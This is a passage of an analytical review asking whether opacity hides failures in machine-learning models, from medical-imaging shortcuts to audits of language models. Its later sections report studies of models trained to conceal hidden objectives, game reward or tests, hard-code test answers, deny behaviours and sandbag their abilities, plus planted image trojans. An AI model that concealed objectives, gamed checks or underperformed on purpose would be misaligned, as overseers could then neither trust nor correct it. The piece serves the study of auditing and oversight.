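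DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, since earlier work had suggested that large ones are especially prone to shortcuts. The performance of a smaller network and a logistic regression fell at least as much at the new hospitals. This is some evidence against blaming complexity, but little evidence about opacity, because people could not have interpreted the regression either. Its inputs were 1,024 features that a large network had computed from each image.

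The researchers conclude that most of the network's performance came from shortcuts. Half of it disappeared at the new hospitals, and some of the rest depended on cues that happened to carry over, such as the patient's position. This conclusion assumes that all the lost performance came from shortcuts. Real signs of disease can also become harder for a network to recognise when hospitals process images differently, so shortcuts may account for a smaller share. The researchers also checked whether the drop in performance arose because the two datasets used different definitions of "COVID-19 positive", but it persisted when they counted only patients whose radiographs showed signs of the disease.

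Testing a network at an outside hospital, the usual safeguard, can miss its reliance on cues that also work there. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network can improve its predictions by recognising men and still pass the outside test.

Opacity played only a limited part in hiding the problem. Anyone who read how the developers had assembled their data could have suspected it, and testing on the Spanish images exposed it without anyone examining the network's internals. But neither the data description nor the test could show which cues the network relied on, and a developer needs to know that to repair the data. Whether explanation methods can reliably identify those cues is a separate question.

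Later work also found that how people collect data matters a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists compiled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The result covers only sharpness and contrast, so those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had used the models his team tested, largely because clinicians were diagnosing COVID-19 with PCR tests.

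### Subgroups that nobody labelled

A test can also miss a failure because nobody recorded what the failing cases have in common. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the middle of the lung and at its edge. If a dataset has only that label, nobody can compute a separate score for each kind of tumour.

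Their most worrying example is collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. He then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The researchers measured the network's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

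A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the network did better on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated than on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. The overall score looked good because about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

These figures are not quite consistent. If all three AUCs were calculated from the same scans without the condition, the overall AUC should be about 0.91, the weighted average of the other two. The researchers may have used different comparison scans for the two groups, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. They also report that 90% of the network's positive calls were correct in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. But that percentage is lower for a rarer group even if the network detects the condition equally well in both, so the AUCs are better evidence.

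Subgroups can also fail without a shortcut like the drain. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed only about four subtle fractures, so the true miss rate for that group could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. Rare subgroups do not always fail. In a set of limb X-rays, only 11% of images showed metal hardware, yet the network detected it better than any other abnormality, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.91 overall.

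Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of searching for bad subgroups:

- Experts list the subgroups in advance and label the test cases accordingly. This misses any subgroup they did not think of.
- An expert reads through the errors for patterns, as the radiologist did with the drains. This can miss rare patterns.
- A computer sorts the cases into clusters by the network's internal numbers, and people inspect the clusters with many errors. For collapsed lung, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. On the limb X-rays the clusters barely differed.

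Two of these don't require seeing inside the network. People found the most dangerous failure in the study by looking at wrong answers and using some medical knowledge. The failure had stayed hidden because a spreadsheet was missing a column, and a readable model scored on the same spreadsheet would have produced the same reassuring average. A doctor reading such a model might, though, have spotted a large weight on "chest drain" before any testing.

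Recent papers treat failures linked to attributes missing from a dataset's records as an open problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correlate with the information developers have about their images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about properties of the image signal that clinics don't record. It also questions clustering images by a network's internal representations, because training encourages the network to discard variation that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, which may include the differences between scanners that an investigator wants to find.

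### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The same model trained again on the same data often fails differently, although shortcuts and unlabelled subgroups suggest otherwise. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models because randomness in training can produce many different networks from one set of instructions.

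*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The developer picks one more or less by accident, and the models may behave differently in conditions nobody tested. This is the Rashomon effect again, except that the paper compares the models' behavior on new data rather than their explanations.

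The simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data can determine only that difference. For illustration, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But in the first version, each case initially infects three others and about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak, while in the second, each case initially infects 1.4 others and the peak is about 4.5%.

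This model is about as readable as a model can be, so opacity does not cause underspecification. Readability does help fix it. An epidemiologist can see that the data do not determine D and can look up how long patients stay infectious, but nobody can do the same for a million unnamed weights.

With neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues had to find the differences between models by experiment. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On the standard test, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict how it would do on the pixelated images.

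They did the same with ten copies of a network that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and random variation in a smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The evidence from skin images was weaker, because only one of the four skin types tested showed variation that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.03), and one such result in four comparisons is not very surprising.

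The study's language model was BERT, which is small by current standards at 340 million parameters. The team trained it five times from scratch and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on this task. The team also measured how closely each model's associations between jobs and gender followed American employment statistics, and the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. So a developer can use the same training procedure and get either a strongly stereotyped model or a much less stereotyped one, with nearly the same task score.

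Linear models have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data by choosing different gene variants from groups of closely correlated ones. All the predictors did about equally well on British people, but their performance on a "non-British" group varied widely.

A developer can detect underspecification by training several copies of a model and seeing where they disagree. Two copies of the image classifier disagreed on about 25% of ordinary test images and 51% of images showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. The comparison requires several training runs, but no correct answers or access to the networks' internals. A shortcut that every copy shares is harder to detect, because the copies may agree with one another and still be wrong.

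### Failures inherited from a foundation model

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on broad data, and add a small task-specific part. Any fault in the shared network can reach many products whose developers never saw the original data. D'Amour and colleagues found an early sign of this in BERT: the random seed of the original training run affected how strongly the adapted models reflected stereotypes.

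Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such faults in image models trained without task labels in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people around him, and researchers use the name for models that are right for the wrong reasons. Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show the effect in unsupervised learning, although *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported it in that branch of the field.

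One of their tests used PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions. They added a COVID-19 classifier, using data from the same two collections that DeGrave and colleagues had combined, but this time some of the negatives also came from the online collection. Accuracy averaged over the two classes was 88.6%. The classifier was right on every negative from the American hospital but gave false alarms on 10 of the 25 negatives (40%) from the online collection. With so few images, the true false-alarm rate for that collection could be anywhere from about 21% to 61%, but it is clearly much worse than the overall accuracy suggests. An analysis of PubMedCLIP itself showed that it rated images as similar partly because both had writing on them.

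CLIP, the general-purpose network from which PubMedCLIP derives, had the same weakness with trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues built a truck classifier on CLIP, and its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they added a logo to every test image. Switching to either of two other foundation models, trained by different methods, would have replaced this hidden failure with another. Those models lost almost no accuracy when the logo was added, but they responded to people in the picture when classifying fish, and the accuracy of one fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on images that all contained people.

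The largest failure in the paper, however, came from a far simpler method, which detects manufacturing defects by measuring how far a new image is, pixel by pixel, from images of good products. It initially missed 4% of defects. When the researchers switched to image-shrinking software that produces smoother images and is generally better, it missed 26%. The method had been relying on fine-grained noise that the new software removed. Its rule fits on one line and anyone can understand it, but reading it doesn't reveal that noise contributes so much to the result.

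### The pneumonia model

In most of these cases, better test data would have helped more than reading the model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example in favour of readable models. A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

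Another team in the project was testing a method that produces readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld from asthmatics the care that had lowered their risk.

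The researchers decided against trying the networks on patients and used logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining it without data from asthmatics. But they worried about what else the network might have learned, because it had no list of rules they could check. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have rated them as low risk as a result.

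Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so a model that rated asthmatics as low risk scored better. Caruana (2022) remarks in the slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that such a model is fine for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care. It becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to choose the care.

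Caruana and colleagues say that if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had "certainly" done so too. This is very likely, but they report no test of it. Testing would have been easy, because anyone with black-box access could have switched asthma on and off in the patients' records and compared the predicted risks. Opacity therefore prevented people from finding out what to suspect, but not from checking a suspicion they already had.

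That is still a serious handicap. The later version of the data describes each patient with 46 features. Testing them one at a time is quick, and a computer can also test all 1,035 pairs, but a person has to decide which results are medically absurd. Larger combinations soon become too many to test. An image has no short list of named features to switch on and off.

The readable models made the same error. The rules, the logistic regression and, two decades later, Caruana's own model all learned that asthma lowers risk. Opacity therefore affected how easily the error could be detected, but not how often it occurred. Nobody was harmed, because the researchers never ran the trial with the networks. Nobody knows whether the networks contained a second dangerous pattern. Rejecting the networks also reduced accuracy, since logistic regression would have sorted some patients wrongly whom a network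 would have sorted correctly.

Caruana and colleagues argue that hospitals no longer have to give up accuracy to get a model people can read. Their 2015 model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, and people can view each one as a graph. On 14,199 patients it reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The older neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model performed roughly as well as they did. But the data were a table of named medical measurements, so the result is little evidence of how well such a model would work on radiographs or text.

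In the model's 56 graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The graphs alone can't confirm this, and the researchers say that somebody would have to investigate before removing the terms. Removing a term may not be enough to eliminate its pattern. A model retrained without the asthma feature could recover part of the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are separate inputs.

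## Whether explanation methods find hidden failures

The pneumonia researchers learned about the asthma problem from a readable rule, and they distrusted the network because it gave them no rules to read. If opacity hides failures in this way, explaining a network should reveal them, unless the explanation misdescribes the network or people don't recognise the fault in an accurate explanation. So when explanation methods miss a fault, opacity may still be hiding it, because the methods may have removed very little of the opacity. Even when they find a fault, opacity was the obstacle only if people could not have found it from the model's outputs.

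To test whether explanation methods find hidden failures, researchers plant a fault in a model and see which investigators find it, because nobody has a complete list of the model's natural failures. The results depend on what access the investigators had and how much they knew beforehand. They also mean little without a comparison to a plain behavioural test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

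### Heat maps of a planted shortcut

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied feature attribution methods such as SHAP, which score each part of an input by its relevance to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images with every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They then gave it pictures of sky and bamboo without any animal, and it sorted 97% of them by background. This plain behavioural test clearly exposed the shortcut, but only someone who already suspected the background would have run it.

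Most of the heat maps showed the shortcut too. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that put all the relevance on the background, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Of 15 methods, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08, although they did best on a second, more lenient comparison.

The methods did worse on other faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, the map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a network trained on the correct label. Some methods also produced nearly the same map after the researchers reset the upper layers of a working network to random values. A sensible-looking map from one of those methods is therefore no evidence that the network still works.

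The same paper reports a study of 54 people, who played quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, the network's predictions and heat maps from three methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. With two of the methods, the median rating was 4 for the sound network and 2 for the faulty one, which relied on backgrounds. With the third method, both networks got a median of 3.

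Most participants noticed that the maps of the background-reliant network did not highlight what they had expected, yet they rejected it less firmly than the networks with other faults. They judged those other networks mainly by their wrong breed labels, not by the maps. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may be peculiar to the task, because participants could judge the predictions for themselves. Someone assessing a credit default model can't tell by looking at a customer whether the prediction is right. Everyone in the study saw heat maps, so it cannot show how people would have done with predictions alone.

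### Shortcuts that users did not know about

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by largely the same team, added that comparison. The researchers trained networks on hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs, and made an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) predict a single class. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched and sound if fewer than 10% did.

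This count is again a behavioural test that doesn't require looking inside the network. It directly measures how much the cue matters, but the tester has to know which cue to add.

On hand radiographs with the tag, the heat maps of faulty networks resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81. But the heat maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, also resembled that map, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. The methods were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

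Hidden failures are harder to find when an engineer has only images without the cue. For this case, the researchers compared the maps of a faulty and a sound network on the same ordinary radiographs. For three of the four methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's guide, so the maps did differ. But this is little help to an engineer who has only one network and no sound one to compare it with, and even two sound networks can have different explanations.

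The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw heat maps from the SmoothGrad method, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user (such as stripes) affects a class. The table gives the median recommendation, again from 1 to 5.

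| Shown to participants | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned people to reject the faulty network conclusively, and that only concept scores did so for people who had been warned. This is correct, but some explanations still helped. Unwarned people who saw only predictions gave the faulty network the same rating as the sound one. Those who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty network one point lower. People who saw influential training images gave both networks the same middling rating. A median of 3 out of 5 means people were unsure. That might lead a careful hospital to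 investigate further, but the hospital would not know from the rating what was wrong.

The predictions-only condition was also a weak behavioural test, because participants looked at outputs that someone else had chosen and could not paste a tag onto an image to see how it affected the output.

Other researchers disagree about how far the negative result generalises. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and notes that there is no generally agreed way to compare them. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, found that existing visualisation methods could detect models with starkly abnormal behaviour but performed poorly on subtler abnormalities. The methods also often failed to identify the inputs that triggered the abnormal behaviour.

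### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Finding unknown cues matters so much because practitioners can test a cue directly once they have guessed it. To check whether a network relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking images that contain the cue and looking at the heat map for the class the cue favours. Anyone who can follow this advice has already guessed the cue, and could instead add it to a hundred ordinary images and count how many predictions change. This takes little more work and avoids the false alarms of the heat maps.

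Behavioural tests therefore already work well for confirming a suspected fault. An explanation would be more useful if it helped people discover a fault they had no reason to suspect, as the asthma rule did, because they cannot design a targeted test for such a fault. The experiments suggest that heat maps are much better at confirming faults than at discovering them. A heat map can highlight only what is in the image being examined, so it cannot highlight the hospital tag if no available image contains it.

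### Planted triggers in an image network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested methods that try to get around this limit by constructing new images. They planted 12 trojans, faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face meant to make the network label any picture "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. The patches and styles worked in 82% to 100% of cases, and the objects in 31% to 43%.

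The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, with images that already contained a trigger patch. Most were little or no better at locating the patch than an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network.

Next they tried nine methods that use the network's internals to construct or search for images that push it towards a chosen wrong answer. They showed the results to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Nine groups of 100 each saw the results of a different method, and a tenth group of 100 saw the results of all nine. People who saw the results of a single method averaged no more than 50% correct, whichever method it was, and no single method worked for the style triggers. If those who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score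 of 50% would mean that about 43% recognised it.

Even this result overstates what an auditor could expect. The researchers aimed the methods at the class that the trojan affected, and participants chose from eight options that included the right answer. An auditor of an unknown network would have to search 1,000 classes without a list of possible answers. Planted triggers also tend to leave unusually strong associations in a network, so natural faults may be harder to find, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

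Routine testing would not have found the patches and styles either, because a test set without smiley faces can't show how the network responds to them. The network lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, so a developer who had the earlier version might have suspected that something had changed. Testing could have exposed the object triggers, because forks appear in ordinary photographs, and a person looking through the images that the network wrongly called "cicada" would have had a fair chance of noticing them. None of the ten groups examined the network's wrong answers this way, so the study doesn't show whether its methods were better than that approach, which exposed the chest drains in the collapsed-lung network.

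### Language models with hidden behaviours

Experiments on language models usually take the form of an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to identify it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from its training reward and to conceal this objective. They then had teams that did not know the objective investigate the model with different levels of access. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

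Four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered. Some of the techniques used in the game also did not require access to the model's internals. One was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal information it has learned not to give as the assistant. Human teams can also play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

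Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They took a language model with 70 billion parameters and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the copies not to confess in two ways, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that there was a hidden behaviour but not which one. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

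With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal numbers did worse, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents that described the behaviour and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

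A tool could also provide good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One hidden behaviour was faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal numbers into features that people can label, found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. This is the second way an explanation can fail to lead to detection, here with an AI rather than a person reading the explanation.

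In another case, the same kind of tool helped a great deal, but a tool without access to the model's internals helped more. On some of the models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder and 15 with the other tool.

The benchmark contains no harmless models, so it cannot measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag one. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. A real auditor who reported ten different problems to a developer, at most one of them real, would still have to determine which one, if any, was real.

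### When a model's own account is wrong

A tool that examines a model's internals may appear useful only because nobody tried asking the model properly. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to rule this out. The team trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give false explanations that named other fields, and some received no training in explanation.

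An AI investigator saw ten of the model's decisions, chosen at random, and had to predict the rest. It knew the names of the fields but not which ones mattered. In some set-ups it also received either the model's stated reason or the output of one internal tool, and in another it received nothing more. The table shows the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly. Guessing would give around 50%.

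| Received in addition to ten decisions | Model without explanation training | Truthful model | Misleading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Program that votes among fitting trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to the decision, was the best internal tool and improved predictions by about four to six points. Most other internal tools made no reliable difference. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from such tools depended mostly on which field was being scored, not on whether the model used it. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best.

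The last row shows the plain behavioural test, a program that generated decision trees fitting the ten known decisions and combined their votes. It used no internals and no language model, yet it came within three or four points of relevance patching in every comparison and almost equalled it on the misleading models. It had an advantage, though, because it was built on the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree.

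Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internal access can add. Let D be the decisions the investigator has seen, V the model's stated reason, W the output of the internal tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Then the best possible accuracy with W exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I is the amount of information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the investigator has already tried the input X on a model that always answers the same way, D contains the answer, I is zero and the tool adds nothing.

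So looking inside a model can help predict its behaviour only by saving queries. Consistent with this, when three decisions were known instead of ten, relevance patching was ahead by about ten points where stated reasons were missing or false, and its lead shrank as the number of known decisions grew. How useful this saving is depends on the number of possible inputs. A computer can try all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no fields, but it can't try every possible radiograph or conversation.

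The investigator in this experiment could not choose its queries. An investigator who can choose them would change one field at a time and check whether the decision changes, which reveals much more than ten random cases.

### Auditing stroke models through queries alone

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, let the auditor choose. They used records from a large stroke trial to train eight models that predict death or dependency from 25 clinical inputs. Two were neural networks and two were sets of decision trees. The other four were of kinds that people can read, namely logistic regressions and additive models like the one Caruana's team built for pneumonia. From each model they made three faulty copies:

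- one underestimated the risk of a subgroup, such as patients with two particular conditions;
- one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, much as the pneumonia models had done with asthma;
- one had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The subgroup faults and the steps each shifted the log-odds by 1.0, enough to change a predicted risk of 50% to 27% or 73%. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could run calculations and get predictions for any patients it made up, but it had no access to the weights. It was not told whether a given model was faulty, although its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report.

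It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and it found the fault in 23 of them. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of fault, also using only queries, found all 24.

GPT-6 Astra found the fault in all six faulty neural networks. It missed only one fault, in a logistic regression, where the reversed effect was the smallest of those planted. The networks' opacity was not an obstacle because GPT-6 Astra never tried to read any of the models. So the earlier suggestion that someone could have caught the asthma pattern by switching asthma on and off in patients' records looks sound.

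Finding the faults was easier than avoiding false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those described real but small features of the model, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model. In 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted fault, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem. On faulty models it nearly always listed the planted fault first, but this order helps only a reader who already knows the model has a fault.

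The auditor also wrote a formula that imitated each model. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predicted log-odds, but they typically had 128 terms. That is too many for a doctor to take in at once, so the formulas explain little by Lipton's standard of simulatability. A relationship can also be present in a model without holding in patients. Of 601 unexpected relationships that the auditor reported in the eight original models, 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairings.

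This success may not carry over to other models. The faults were large, artificial and of kinds the auditor had been told about. The model's 25 named inputs were also easy to explore one at a time. Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two networks, which barely improved its description of them, but neither network had a planted fault, so the comparison does not show whether weights help find faults.

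### The dispute over audit access

Outside auditors generally get only black-box access to AI models before release, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is too little for a rigorous audit. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine the model's internals, and train the model further to see what it can do. An auditor who can only query the model will find a fault only if a query happens to trigger it. This argument is serious because there are so many possible inputs that a behaviour triggered only by one rare phrase could go unnoticed through millions of ordinary queries.

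Some of the best recent support for the argument comes from training models further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours without a resource-intensive search through prompts, even when the auditor does not know what triggers them. The paper tests this only in controlled settings and leaves comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

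*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by contrast, treats black-box access as the minimum auditors need and lists its advantages: the same test works on any kind of model, queries avoid the risks of stronger access, and the results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice. Queries record the model's actual outputs, whereas a heat map or an internal feature may misrepresent the model. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access.

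Recent comparisons mostly favour behavioural testing. In *AuditBench* the best tools did not use the model's internals, and in *Pando* a simple voting program did nearly as well as the best tool that used internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for unexpected differences between two models, such as an old version and its replacement. A language model that compared their outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

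The advantage varies, though. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical language models and gave an AI auditor three tools that work on a model's internals, in addition to prompting. All three helped the auditor identify biases about race, but one, which pushes the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction, lowered the auditor's success rate for age by 0.21. With prompting alone, the auditor's success depended largely on how often the model expressed its bias in words.

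"Black-box" access can include more than an ordinary customer gets. The best tools in *AuditBench* needed access that let them start the model's reply, write from the user's side of the conversation or bypass the chat format. Auditors don't have that access if a developer gives them only a chat window.

Another problem is that all these faults were planted. Narrow extra training can leave clear traces inside a model, which should favour tools that examine its internals. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit. Faults that develop gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

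The evidence so far suggests that current tools for inspecting a model's internals add little to a well-designed set of queries when a fault appears in a reasonable share of ordinary inputs. For faults with rare triggers, there is still a strong theoretical case for deeper access, but in the image experiment the tools available in 2023 performed poorly even when people knew which wrong answer to look for.

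### Finding a fault and repairing it

An auditor can find a fault without learning how to remove it. In the stroke experiment, the researchers had added each fault to the finished model's output, so an owner who knew its exact form could reverse it. If a subgroup's predicted risk was 1.0 too low in log-odds, the owner could add 1.0 back. Natural faults are seldom so easy to remove. In the pneumonia data, for example, wheezing could have brought back part of the asthma pattern after it was removed.

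Access to a model matters more for repairing faults than for detecting them, because retraining requires the model's weights and usually its data. The developer has both, so an outside auditor can report a fault and leave the repair to the developer. Repair is therefore a weak reason to give auditors access.

Repairing a model can be easier than detecting its hidden failure. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators tried to tell which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified only one model correctly at first and two later, with several false alarms. Further training, however, restored the full abilities of every model that had hidden them. When a repair takes little effort and doesn't harm sound models, a developer can apply it to all of them without first finding out which ones need it.

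### Trust in explained models

Critics also worry that explanations raise people's trust in a model without improving their judgement of it. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment on bail decisions supports this, since a more acceptable explanation led people to trust a model more. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which heat maps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output on new images. People in that position may overestimate how well they understand the model.

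In the study with 200 participants, by contrast, unwarned people trusted the faulty network less when they saw an explanation, and warned people trusted the sound network more when they saw heat maps. So explanations do not always produce false confidence. Their effect seems to depend on whether they look reasonable to the reader, but a reasonable-looking explanation is poor evidence that the model is sound, especially with methods whose maps hardly change when parts of the network are randomized. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations to make a model look better than it is.

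How much reassurance an audit provides when it finds nothing depends on how often it detects faults and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose that one model in five has a hidden fault, and that an audit detects it 35.5% of the time, as the chat-only investigator in *AuditBench* did, and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model is faulty falls from 20% to about 14%. With the best tool's detection rate of 58.0%, it falls to about 9.5%. False alarms would weaken this reassurance. If the chat-only audit also flagged 35.5% of sound models, finding nothing would leave the probability at 20%. The reassurance would also be weaker if real faults were harder to find than the planted ones.

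## Concept drift and the estimation of its effect

An audit describes a model at one moment. If the world then changes, a model that was sound when audited can start making systematic errors, and its owner needs to estimate how much worse it has become. People who worry about opacity say that opacity makes this estimate harder. Cohen and colleagues mostly blame the number of parameters instead, so there are two claims to check.

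### Ways in which data can change

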